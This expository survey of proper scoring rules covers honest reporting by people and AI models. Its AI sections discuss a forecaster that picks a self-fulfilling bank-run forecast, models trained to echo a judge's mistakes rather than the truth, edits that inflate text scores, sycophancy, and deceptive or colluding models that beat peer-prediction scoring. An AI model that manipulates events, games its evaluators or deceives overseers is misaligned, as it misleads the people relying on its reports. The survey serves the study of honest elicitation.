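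The drawback is that the penalty for misreporting becomes very uneven. With k = 8, the penalty for the same misreport is about 55 times as large near 75% as near 25%. With k = 40, it is almost 500 million times as large, so the respondent has practically no incentive to be careful about low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

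With three outcomes, even making the stakes uneven doesn't help. For any amount of influence, there is an error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. When the influence is small, this error shrinks only in proportion to it.

### Choosing reports without exploiting their influence

Even if the respondent reports only fixed points, a scoring rule can reward it for choosing a harmful one. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after a report of r is

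r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest. Under the quadratic rule, the two extreme ones each score 0.91, and the AI has no reason to prefer the one that leaves the bank safe. If it may also lie, its best report is that a run is certain. This makes the true probability 95% and earns an expected score of 0.946.

In all the remedies that Oesterheld and colleagues propose, the respondent chooses its report as if the report had no effect on the event. In one, repeated risk minimisation, the respondent gives the best report for the current probability, sees how the probability changes, and updates its report. In the example where the probability is 0.2 + 0.4r, a respondent that starts at 0 next reports 0.2, then 0.28 and 0.312, and approaches the honest 1/3. Updating the report in small steps leads to the same report under suitable conditions.

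In the bank example, this procedure leads to 10% from any starting point below 60% and to 90% from any above it. The respondent no longer picks the forecast that scores best, but the procedure doesn't make it pick the one best for the bank's customers either.

A prediction market can work similarly. If each trader has only a small weight in the market, none can move the forecast enough to profit from its effect on the outcome, and the forecast ends up close to a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues also mention earlier proposals to have an AI predict hypothetical worlds that its forecast can't affect.

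Training a model only on past events, which its forecasts can't influence, removes the direct reward for influencing events to improve its score. Hudson warns that this behaviour could still emerge. A model that has learned to search for high-scoring reports might start to influence events once its forecasts can affect them. Developers or customers who keep the best-scoring models could also favour those that make events easier to predict, even if nobody trained them to do so.

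## Scoring answers that nobody can check

Every payment rule so far compares the report with something the asker can observe, such as an event that happens later or a computation step it can repeat. But nobody may ever find out whether a long proof contains a gap or whether a reviewer believes what she wrote. In such cases, the asker can still compare the answer with a judge's verdict, a reference text or other respondents' answers. A proper scoring rule then rewards an honest forecast of that verdict, text or set of answers, which may differ from the truth.

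### Scoring against a judge

Suppose a judge decides yes-or-no questions and is wrong 20% of the time, whichever answer is right. A respondent with belief p expects a verdict of yes with probability

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

If the respondent is 90% sure of yes, the verdict has a 74% chance of being yes. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 74% scores 0.808 on average and reporting 90% scores 0.782, so the respondent does best by understating its belief. A respondent that is certain of yes would report 80%.

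An asker who knows the error rate can work backwards from 74% to 90%, or can correct the payment:

[0.8 · S(q, verdict) − 0.2 · S(q, opposite verdict)] / 0.6

The corrected score averages S(q, 1) if the truth is yes and S(q, 0) if it is no, so the respondent does best by reporting its belief about the truth. But the asker has to know the judge's error rate well. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time and the asker corrects for 20%, a respondent who is 90% sure does best by reporting 100%.

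The correction also requires that the respondent cannot predict the judge's errors. Suppose one question in five contains a trick that the respondent recognises but that always fools the judge, and the judge is right on all the others. The error rate is still 20%. On a trick question whose true answer is no, the uncorrected quadratic rule gives a score of 0 for honest certainty and 1 for the lie. The correction widens the gap, giving −0.33 for honesty and 1.33 for the lie.

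### Why correct feedback may not produce an honest model

Developers who train a model on human judgments face this problem whenever the model has information that its judges lack. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask whether any training method can guarantee an honest model in that case. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. For example, a referee who believes a mistaken linesman and rules accordingly is honest but not truthful.

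They represent training as a network of variables connected by cause and effect. The reward can depend only on the variables that the developers observe. In one example, a model labels code as correct or faulty, and a human engineer checks the labels. The engineer can judge simple code but misses subtle faults.

The first of Friedl and colleagues' two main theorems covers judges who make learnable mistakes in training, meaning that the model's best guess about the verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. If the reward is 1 for matching the verdict and 0 otherwise, every fully capable model gives the judge's answer on those questions instead of its own. They call such a model an evaluation simulator.

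Random mistakes do less harm when the model has to give an answer instead of a probability. With the judge who is wrong 20% of the time on either answer, the verdict the judge is more likely to give is always the one more likely to be true. But if a judge errs more often on one answer than the other, the model can learn that pattern even if the errors are random. Suppose the engineer approves all correct code and 60% of faulty code. A model that gives a program a 30% chance of being correct expects approval with a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, so it maximizes its expected score by calling the program correct.

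The second theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. During training, the goals "say what is true" and "say what the judge will believe" then produce the same answers. Training based only on the answers can't distinguish between the two goals, so it may produce the simulator. The answers differ only later, on questions the judge gets wrong.

Together, the theorems imply that training on questions that are too hard for the judge rewards answers that match the judge's mistakes. But if developers leave those questions out, nothing in the feedback determines how the model will answer them.

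The second theorem assumes that training doesn't favour any of the models that perform perfectly on the training questions over the others. Real training methods may favour honesty or imitation, perhaps because one is simpler to learn. The theorem gives no probability for either. It also doesn't cover methods that inspect the model's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a source of feedback. They assume that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it may be in practice.

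A proper scoring rule is designed for a respondent who wants a high score, and it rewards each report. Friedl and colleagues instead want a model that answers honestly after training, when its answers are no longer rewarded. They also study single assertions rather than probabilities. Asking for probabilities wouldn't get around the second theorem, because a model can give a probability for the verdict as easily as it can guess the verdict. It would also make random errors matter, as in the example where 90% became 74%.

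(They cite a theorem by Claudio Heinrich that no scoring rule can elicit the most likely value of a quantity. That result concerns continuous quantities. With a fixed list of answers, paying one point for the right answer is enough.)

### Turning text into claims

Most answers are neither a probability nor a yes or no. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, use a language model to turn written answers into claims that a proper scoring rule can score. They test this on courses in which students review each other's homework, treating the instructor's review as the truth.

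For each homework problem, the language model summarises the instructor's reviews of many submissions as a list of points, such as "the proof omits the base case". It then marks whether each review agrees with, disagrees with or doesn't mention each point. The frequency of each fault in the instructor's reviews gives a starting probability for each point. The language model marks the student's review in the same way, and a scoring rule compares the two sets of marks.

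Under one of the rules, the student says only whether a fault seems more or less likely than usual. Suppose 20% of submissions omit the base case.

| Student's review | Fault present | Fault absent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the fault | 1.00 | 0.375 |
| Says there is no such fault | 0.00 | 0.625 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A student who hasn't checked expects 0.50 from all three, so guessing brings no gain. One who has checked expects 0.70 on average. (These payments use a corrected formula. The one that Wu and Hartline print would pay a student who knows nothing 0.75 for denying the fault.)

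Wu and Hartline assume that a student either knows the truth or knows only the usual frequency. Without that assumption, the rule can reward overstatement. A student who puts the chance of the fault at 30% has an expected score of 0.56 for asserting it outright and 0.50 for leaving it out.

In their data, the text scores agreed better with students' overall grades than the instructor's own marks for the reviews did.

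The scoring rule is proper for the claims that the language model extracts, which may not be the claims the student made. Random misreading does little harm. If the model mistakes "fault" for "no fault" 10% of the time, and vice versa, a student who knows the fault is there still expects a score of 0.90 for saying so. Students who know the answer still maximize their expected score by being honest, as long as the model reads more than half of such statements correctly. Predictable misreading is worse, because students can choose the wording that scores best.

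In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a writer could game the score a text receives. They edited peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions from seven datasets. Some edits, such as deleting every other sentence, remove information and should lower the score. Others, such as adding filler sentences or making the wording more extreme, add nothing of substance and shouldn't raise it. When they asked a language model to grade the texts directly, its scores agreed best with human ratings, but the edits that added nothing of substance could inflate those scores.

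Scores based on mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about another, were harder to inflate. The best of them splits the reference text into separate claims and uses a language model to check whether the answer supports each one. It then subtracts the result of the same check on a reference text from an unrelated task. If the answer is a review that supports three of four claims in the right reference and one of four in the unrelated one, the difference is 0.50. Adding generic praise that supports one more claim in each leaves the difference unchanged.

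Rewriting an answer without learning more about the task can't increase its mutual information with the reference, but a language model can only estimate this information. If the average estimate is within ε of the true value for the original answers and for every manipulated version, no manipulation raises the average score by more than 2ε. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this accuracy requirement is strong. A respondent trained on the score will tend to find the texts that the scoring model misjudges most, and the average estimate must be within ε for those too.

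### Asking what others will say

If there is no reference text either, the asker can compare respondents with each other. Paying for agreement is the simplest method, but it gives people with unusual opinions a reason to hide them. In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum, which avoids this by asking two linked questions: what is your answer, and what share of the others will give each answer? *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) sets out the two scores that make up the payment.

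For a respondent who gives answer k, the information score is

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)

where x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who give that answer and ȳₖ is the share that the group predicted, averaged geometrically. The score is positive if the answer is more common than the group predicted.

The prediction score is

Σ x̄ⱼ · ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

where yⱼ is the share that the respondent predicted for answer j. This is a version of the logarithmic rule. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

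Suppose a large group reads a long proof, and everyone knows beforehand that either 40% or 10% of readers will find a gap, with both cases equally likely. A reader who finds a gap takes it as evidence for the first case, so she gives that case an 80% chance and predicts that 34% of readers will report a gap. A reader who finds none gives the first case a 40% chance and predicts 22%. The table gives the information scores if everyone else is honest.

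| Answer | If 40% find a gap | If 10% find a gap | Expected by a reader who found one | Expected by a reader who found none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gap" | 0.42 | −0.83 | **0.17** | −0.33 |
| "No gap" | −0.20 | 0.16 | −0.12 | **0.02** |

Both readers do best by answering honestly. The reader who found a gap expects to be in the minority, so if the asker rewarded agreement, she would do better to deny the gap. Under the Truth Serum, she does better to report it, because she expects more people to have found a gap than the group will predict.

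In a large group, a reader's own answer barely changes the shares, so the prediction score doesn't influence what she says about the proof. In a small group, a reader can by herself make an answer surprisingly common. With three readers, one who found no gap expects a combined score of −0.12 if she answers honestly and 0.37 if she claims to have found one. With 64 readers, honesty is better by about 0.3. The group size at which honesty becomes best depends on respondents' initial beliefs, which the asker doesn't know.

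### Training a model not to flatter

Language models often change a correct answer when the user disagrees, which is called sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues used the Truth Serum to train against it without telling the model which answers were right. For each question, they sampled 64 responses from the same model and treated each as a separate respondent. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". They then reinforced the responses that scored above average.

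A proof shows that in a large enough group, a response that repeats the user's opinion regardless of its own view earns less on average than an honest one. The proof treats each response as having a private opinion, drawn at random from the answers the model might give, and assumes that responses can reason about how the others will answer.

The main experiment used SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and 1,000 true-or-false questions, 100 of them for testing. Each training question came with a user's opinion. Adding the user's opinion changed 23% of the model's test answers before training and 4% after. Accuracy with the opinion rose from 80% to 93%, but accuracy without it fell by two points.

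The table compares this with other rewards and training methods, in percentage points.

| Training | Uses right answers? | Change in share of answers that flip | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Serum, both scores | No | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | No | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | No | −14 | +11 |
| Peer Truth Serum | No | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Truth Serum | No | +11 | −13 |
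| Reward for correctness | Yes | −18 | +17 |
| Examples with invented user opinions | Yes | −23 | +22 |

The Peer Truth Serum rewards a response for matching another one, and rewards it more if the answer has been rare in the past. The Robust Truth Serum also rewards matching but has no bonus for rare answers. Its theoretical guarantee holds even for groups of three, yet in this experiment it made sycophancy worse. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that it failed because it lacks the bonus, but they note that its scores are also much noisier, which could explain the failure too.

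The results only partly fit the theory, in which the whole disadvantage of sycophantic answers comes from the information score. As the researchers expected, using that score alone made the model much worse, because nothing then keeps the predictions accurate. But the prediction score alone worked nearly as well as both together, even though it doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this. One of their suggestions is that the prompt, which tells the model that surprisingly common answers earn a reward, may discourage flattery by itself.

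The effect was also weaker on other models. Under the ordinary prompt, the share of flipped answers rose slightly for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. It fell by nine points for Phi-3-mini, but the researchers chose that version of the model by hand after looking at its accuracy. In a separate test with five rounds of pressure, all five models held their position longer on average, and the increase was significant for three of them. Each result comes from a single training run.

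If the right answers are available, training on them takes much less computation. The method with invented user opinions used about one eightieth as much and had slightly better results.

### Letting one answer predict another

The Truth Serum needs a short list of possible answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score free text with a form of peer prediction that involves three roles. A model called the expert estimates how likely one participant, the target, was to write its answer. The expert then reads the answer of another participant, the source, and estimates again. The source earns

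ln Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − ln Pr(target's answer)

If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the source's reward is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Participants take turns as source and target. The expert is a separate model, and the asker can use the logarithmic rule to reward its estimates.

If everyone starts with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues extend this result to participants with different starting beliefs, if the groups of participants and experts are both large and varied. For example, their formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts for a question with four possible answers, moderate variation in beliefs (both variation constants set to 1), a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. Their training experiment had four participants and one expert,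 so it tests whether the method works far outside the conditions of the proof.

In that experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then generated new answers with four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and trained the damaged model to prefer answers with high peer scores over those with low ones. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 covering 85 subjects. Training on peer scores restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

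Qiu and colleagues also tested whether peer scores could separate honest answers from deceptive ones. A language model acting as a judge did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer scores still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert, and tended to work better as the gap widened. They compare the expert to a juror. A weak juror relies more on witnesses than a capable one, who can mostly work out the answer alone, so a misleading witness harms the weak juror's judgment more and earns a lower score. The pattern also held for a model that ordinary training on human feedback had taught to mislead people.

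Other results from the same paper are less encouraging. In tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of a model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models were used. The highest figure came when the expert was larger than the participants, contrary to the general trend.

Honest answers can still be wrong, and peer scores were a poor guide to correctness. Their correlation with it was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters, −0.04 for one with 3 billion and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. For a 7-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.24. When averaged by subject, peer scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02) and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). Writing style may also affect scores of this type, since Xu and colleagues report that it can interfere with methods based on the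 probability of each word.

### When peers agree for the wrong reasons

If all respondents give the same answer regardless of what they think, a reward for agreement pays them the maximum. Under the Truth Serum they earn nothing, because an answer that everyone gives and everyone predicts is no more common than expected. Mytsyk and colleagues also prove that a large group can't raise its average information score by agreeing on some other way of answering.

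That removes the reward for empty agreement, but it doesn't move a model away from such agreement once it is there. Training relies on differences between scores, and in a unanimous group all the scores are the same. The group can also score higher as it approaches unanimity, while its predictions lag behind its answers. Two of the training runs ended with a model that gave the same answer whether or not the user had stated an opinion, which made its sycophancy score perfect. Only its accuracy of about 50% revealed the problem.

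A group can also reverse every answer. If readers who found a gap all say "no gap" and the others say "gap", each reader gets exactly the score that honest answers would have received, as long as their predictions take the reversal into account. Mutual information is no lower either, because a review that always states the opposite is just as informative to someone who knows it is reversed. Mytsyk and colleagues reply that a model starts training close to honest, and that any mixture of honest and reversed answers scores lower than either alone. Training would therefore have to pass through lower scores to reach the reversed answers.

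Deliberate collusion is harder to rule out, because the theorems of Qiu and colleagues cover only participants who deceive alone. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half the group was deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher at that point, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. With the smaller expert, a deceptive participant could still generally score higher by switching to honesty, even if nobody else switched.

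Copies of one model can agree on a mistake without colluding. Suppose each of five copies is wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and no copy disagrees to reveal the mistake. The Truth Serum doesn't solve this, because it rewards a model for reporting what it believes. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve a false belief. Combining models from different developers may help, as long as they haven't learned the same misconceptions from similar data.

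The Truth Serum can also penalize a respondent who knows more than everyone else. Suppose 63 of 64 readers have missed a gap, and all 64 predict that 5% will report one. The only reader who found it gets an information score of ln(0.0156/0.05), or −1.16, for reporting it and 0.05 for keeping quiet. Qiu and colleagues argue that their method can reward such a respondent, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. This requires the expert to infer those mistakes from the right answer, which seems hard for a model with 135 million parameters.

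### Markets that settle on their own prices

A prediction market normally pays traders after the event has happened. If nobody will ever observe the event, the market can use its own final price to settle bets, for example by drawing yes with a probability equal to that price. Every price is then self-fulfilling, because the final price determines the outcome it forecasts.

Suppose all the traders believe that yes has an 80% chance, and the market uses the quadratic rule. If everyone reports 80%, each expects a score of 0.84. If everyone reports 50%, each expects 0.75, and a trader who instead reports her true belief before the final trade expects only 0.66. If everyone reports 100%, each earns 1. Expected scores under the quadratic rule are highest when the result used for scoring is certain, and here the traders can make it certain by all reporting 100%.

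Della Penna's condition for audits that a respondent can influence shows how limited the protection is. Even if the traders have no outside interest, honesty must earn more than any lie by a margin greater than 2Lε, where L is again how strongly the payment depends on the verdict and ε is how far a report can shift the verdict's probability. On a yes-or-no question, misreporting a belief by d loses at most 2Ld under any proper rule, so the condition never covers lies of size ε or smaller. If the market settles on the average of 20 traders' reports, each trader can shift it by up to five percentage points, so lies of up to five points remain possible. If it settles on the last report, the last trader controls the outcome, and the condition covers no lies.

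The asker can reduce ε by ending the market at a random moment, so that no trader knows whose report will be last. The asker can also settle the market using the opinion of a separate panel that the traders can't influence. The traders then forecast the panel's opinion, including its mistakes, unless the asker also runs random audits against real outcomes.

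## How people and language models respond to scoring rules in practice

The calculations so far assume that the respondent, or the training procedure, finds the report with the highest expected score. People often miss it, even when it is a number shown on their screen. Explaining the payment in detail can make them miss it more often.

### When explaining the payment does harm

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, showed undergraduates a red urn and a blue urn, told them the probability that the computer had picked the red one, and asked them to report that probability, so any other number was a false report. The students were paid under a binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, here $8. A report of q gave a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. An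 honest report gives the best overall chance of winning, so the rule should elicit honest reports even from people who dislike risk.

Four groups faced the same payment but learned different amounts about it.

| What subjects learned about the payment | False reports |
|---|---|
| The chances of winning for every report | Frequent, and pulled towards 50% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | Less frequent but still common, with no pull towards 50% |
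| No figures | Much less frequent, with no systematic bias |
| Figures only as feedback after each round | As rare as without figures at first, rising to the level of the first group |

In *Belief Elicitation*, an earlier working paper on the experiment, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) reported an error rate above 40% with full information. Only 15% of participants consistently told the truth, although the instructions said that honesty gave the best chance of winning.

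People may misreport because they compare the changes in their chances of winning without weighting them by probability. If the probability of red is 80%, reporting 70% instead raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue, and lowers it from 96% to 91% if it is red. Without weighting, this looks like a gain of 15 points and a loss of 5. The misreport lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, because small misreports reduce the expected score only slightly under any smooth proper rule. Danz and colleagues also asked a separate group to choose directly among the pairs of chances, without mentioning beliefs, and most people failed to choose the best pair.

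The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated Niederle and Vesterlund's experiment on gender and competition, in which subjects estimate their own rank. As in the original, when subjects saw no figures on the payment, men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain why more men chose to compete. The gap in confidence disappeared when subjects saw the figures.

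In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) found that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which compares the report with a random number. Subjects spent as much time on the task either way but misunderstood the incentives. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed such tests and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. Daniel Banko-Ferran and colleagues compared these methods online with simply asking people what they believe. The theoretical advantages of the paid methods did not always produce better data, according to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* (190researchblog).

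### Confusion or manipulation

A false report may be an attempt to earn more or a mistake, and researchers can't tell which from the reported number alone. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel had pairs of students agree on their answers in a chat window. Two people then independently searched the transcripts for teams that experimented with the payoff calculator or reported something different from the belief they had stated.

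Some teams faced the binarized rule and others a price list. A price list has 100 rows, each offering a choice between $8 if the event occurs and $8 with a stated probability, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The experimenter pays for one random row, and the subject's report is the probability in the row where she switches from the first option to the second. She only has to choose the better option in each row, whereas under the binarized rule she must also combine her own belief with the stated chances. The drawback is that a price list penalizes misreports less. Misreporting by d lowers the chance of winning by d²/2, half as much as under the binarized rule.

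The table gives the share of team answers that were wrong. In the last two questions, teams had to update a probability after seeing one or two marbles drawn from a jar.

| Question | Binarized rule | Price list | No figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar with 60% red marbles | 0.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| Coin flip | 6.9% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Update after one marble | 59.5% | 54.1% | 73.1% |
| Update after two marbles | 94.7% | 93.5% | 100% |

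Errors were rare on easy questions and common on hard ones, whether or not the teams knew the figures. Under the binarized rule, 16 of 61 teams experimented with the calculator, nearly always on hard or subjective questions. Teams departed from a stated belief in only 8 of 671 answers. In one, a team that started at 90% on a question about the capital of Australia reported 100% after the calculator showed a higher chance of winning. Other errors were misunderstandings. One team compromised on 55% for a coin flip because one member thought heads was always more likely.

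Healy and Kagel also tried a linear rule, which rewards lying. For the jar with 60% red marbles, reporting 100% raises the chance of winning from 52% to 60%. All 30 teams still reported 60%, as did about 90% of the people who answered alone. Healy and Kagel see this as a sign that people dislike lying and don't respond much to incentives.

If so, few people are likely to work out which lies would raise their scores on linked questions. The respondent who overstated a belief by 12.5 percentage points to get an easier follow-up gained only 0.016 points, where a perfect answer earns 1, and had no calculator to show the gain.

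Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh students misreported so much more because of the screen, which had a slider that was hard to set exactly and showed the true probability in small type. When they ran a version of the experiment online with typed answers, the results depended on the interface. They also changed several other features, so they don't call it a failed replication. Their own easy probability questions had answers of 50% and 60%, which left little room for a pull towards the middle. They recommend using the price list, explaining it only in the instructions, and telling subjects that honesty maximizes their expected earnings.

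### Dislike of risk and stakes in the outcome

A respondent who understands the payment rule may still misreport to avoid risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success. Under a quadratic rule worth up to $100, an honest report pays $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, or $81.25 on average. Reporting 50% pays $75 either way, which a sufficiently cautious analyst prefers.

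More moderate caution distorts reports less. Liu and Saona model risk aversion with the utility function −e^(−θz), where z is the payment and a larger θ means more caution. If the top score is 1 and θ is 2, the analyst values a fair coin toss between 0 and 1 at only 0.28. Her best report is about 64% instead of 75%.

An asker who knows her utility function can adjust the payment to cancel the distortion. If h is the ordinary quadratic score, the asker can pay

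ln(2/(2 − h))/θ

Her expected utility is then a constant plus a positive multiple of the expected value of h, so honesty is again best. Liu and Saona generalize Savage's result by proving that a rule is proper for this respondent exactly when the transformed payments e^(−θs), where s is the payment, come from the tangents of a positive concave curve.

But the asker rarely knows θ. Apart from reports of 0 or 100%, only two kinds of fixed money payment are proper for every θ: a flat fee, and a payment that depends only on whether the outcome the respondent called more likely occurs. Neither can elicit an exact probability, so experimenters pay in chances of winning a prize.

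Liu and Saona also ask which rule gives a cautious analyst the strongest incentive to do research that takes effort before reporting, if payments must stay between 0 and 1. With two outcomes, one optimal rule bases the payment only on whether her report is above or below the belief she would have held without the research. But this rule gives her no strict reason to report 90% rather than 80%.

Paying in chances of a prize doesn't help when the prize itself is worth more after one outcome than after the other. In Tsakas (2021), *Identification of misreported beliefs*, the odds that a respondent reports equal the odds she believes, multiplied by

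(value of the prize if the event occurs) / (value of the prize if it does not)

Suppose a supporter gives her candidate a 50% chance of winning the election and would enjoy the prize 1.5 times as much after a victory. She would then report odds of 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%.

Tsakas detects whether someone has overstated her candidate's chances of winning by offering her a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives her a prize and sends a donation to the candidate's campaign, and tails does neither. In the second, heads gives her the prize and tails sends the donation. The donation makes victory more likely, so someone who values the prize more if her candidate wins prefers the first toss. Choosing it shows that she overstated the candidate's chances, but not by how much.

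### Hedging and paying for one question at random

Paying for several questions together lets a cautious respondent use her report on one question to insure against a low payment on another. For example, she might hold a bet that pays $1 if an event occurs, believe the event has a 60% chance, and also receive a quadratic score in dollars for reporting that belief.

| Report | Total if the event occurs | Total if it does not | Expected total |
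|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | $1.84 | $0.64 | $1.36 |
| 50% | $1.75 | $0.75 | $1.35 |
| 30% | $1.51 | $0.91 | $1.27 |
| 0% | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Reporting 50% raises her lowest possible total by 11 cents and lowers her average total by only one cent. If her utility were the square root of the money she receives, she would report about 58% without the bet and 50% with it. Risk aversion accounts for two percentage points of the distortion and hedging for the other eight.

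In 2010, Mariana Blanco and colleagues compared subjects who could hedge between a game and a belief report with subjects who could not. They found little hedging unless the opportunity was very prominent. When the opportunity was easy to see and the incentive was strong, many subjects hedged, and some changed their own play because they expected others to hedge.

The usual remedy is to pay for either the bet or the report, chosen at random. The respondent never receives both payments, so they can't use one to hedge the other. In the example, the respondent goes back to reporting 58%. Paying in chances of winning a prize would remove the remaining two-point error.

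In 2018, Yaron Azrieli, Christopher Chambers and Paul Healy showed when experimenters can pay for one randomly chosen decision without giving subjects a reason to misreport their preferences. The list of questions must be fixed in advance, and replacing the outcome of any one decision with something the subject prefers must always make the whole package better for her. Someone who especially values certainty can violate the second condition. She might choose a sure $3 over a gamble when that is the only decision she makes, but choose the gamble when the decision has only a 50% chance of counting, because then neither option offers certainty.

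Tsakas's test needs random payment for another reason. If the experimenter might make the campaign donation while the belief report still counted, the subject would factor the possible donation into the report. The experimenter therefore carries out the coin toss only if it is the task chosen for payment.

### When an answer sets the next stakes

Random payment doesn't remove the incentive to lie when one answer changes the next question. Economists face this problem with the trade-off method, which Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe introduced in 1996 to measure how much people value money. The experimenter might ask what amount x makes "$x on heads, $5 on tails" as good as "$20 on heads, $10 on tails". Someone who cares only about expected money says $25. The experimenter then uses that answer to ask what amount makes "$x on heads, $5 on tails" as good as "$25 on heads, $10 on tails".

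A higher first answer therefore raises the prizes in the second question. Suppose the experimenter rewards each answer by drawing a random amount between $20 and $60. If the draw is at least the stated x, the subject plays the gamble with the drawn amount on heads and $5 on tails. Otherwise, she plays the alternative. If she says $40 instead of $25, she loses an average of $1.41 on the first question but gains an average of $3.28 on the second. If the experimenter pays for only one of the two questions, chosen at random, she still gains an average of 94 cents by lying.

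A subject can exploit the method only if she notices that her own answer has reappeared, and experimenters have often relied on her not noticing. Healy and Kagel's results with a linear rule offer some indirect support for this approach, since most people told the truth even when a calculator showed them a better report. But a subject who goes through many rounds has more chances to notice.

The Prince method, which Cathleen Johnson and colleagues published in 2021, removes the incentive by using the sealed envelope described earlier. Suppose the envelope offers a choice between a gamble that pays $20 on heads and $10 on tails and one that pays $33 on heads and $5 on tails. A subject who claims to need at least $40 on heads to take the second gamble would get the first, which is worth $4 less to her. Her exaggeration can still raise the amounts in later questions, but not the amounts in the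 envelope. Johnson and colleagues reported that the method gave better results than ordinary random payment in a direct comparison.

### Prizes for the best forecaster

People get more practice in public forecasting contests than in a laboratory session, and they often have stronger reasons to look for an advantage. If only the highest score wins, an accurate forecaster may need to exaggerate their forecasts to win.

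Suppose an event has a 70% chance of occurring. Nine forecasters report 50%, 55% and so on up to 90%, and a tenth knows the true probability. The highest report wins if the event occurs, and the lowest wins if it doesn't.

| Tenth forecaster's report | Expected quadratic score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 0.79 | 0% |
| 45% | 0.73 | 30% |
| 95% | 0.73 | 70% |

The honest report has the best expected score but can never win. If the others anticipate this, they will also move towards the extremes.

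Adding questions to a contest weakens the incentive to distort forecasts, because luck matters less. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a perfectly informed forecaster against 30 rivals in a contest with five questions about continuous quantities. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she was honest, 16.2% when she distorted one forecast optimally, and 17.3% when she distorted two. Each strategy was simulated 5,000 times, so the gain from distortion is probably real, but the difference between one distortion and two could be chance. In contests with more than about ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

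One proposal is to distribute prizes by lottery, with more tickets for higher scores, so that forecasters try to maximize their expected score. However, a lottery doesn't change the prestige of coming first. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, recruited "Superforecasters" from its top 2%, so a forecaster who wanted that title still had a reason to gamble.

When forecasters choose their own questions, average scores also reward them for skipping uncertain ones. A forecaster who answers only questions with a true probability of 5%, and always reports 5%, has an average squared error of 0.0475. Another who is just as accurate but also answers an equal number of 50% questions averages 0.149, about three times as much. A forecaster with an average of 0.16 should expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability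 exactly. A report between 40% and 60% would worsen her average whatever happened.

Adding up each forecaster's scores relative to the others' removes this reason to skip questions but rewards copying. If two people report 20% and 60%, a third who reports their average, 40%, has a squared error 0.04 lower than the average of theirs, whether or not the event occurs. She can gain points this way on every question where the others disagree, even if she knows nothing about it.

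Sempere and Lawsen also found that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule was not proper. It stopped averaging when a question ended early, the flaw that Metaculus avoids by counting the remaining days as zeros. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a question resolves yes within two weeks, and otherwise it resolves no after a year. The best report for the first two weeks is 74%. (For an event with a 1% chance of occurring on the first day of a two-year question, they print a best report of 99.86%, but their method gives 88%.)

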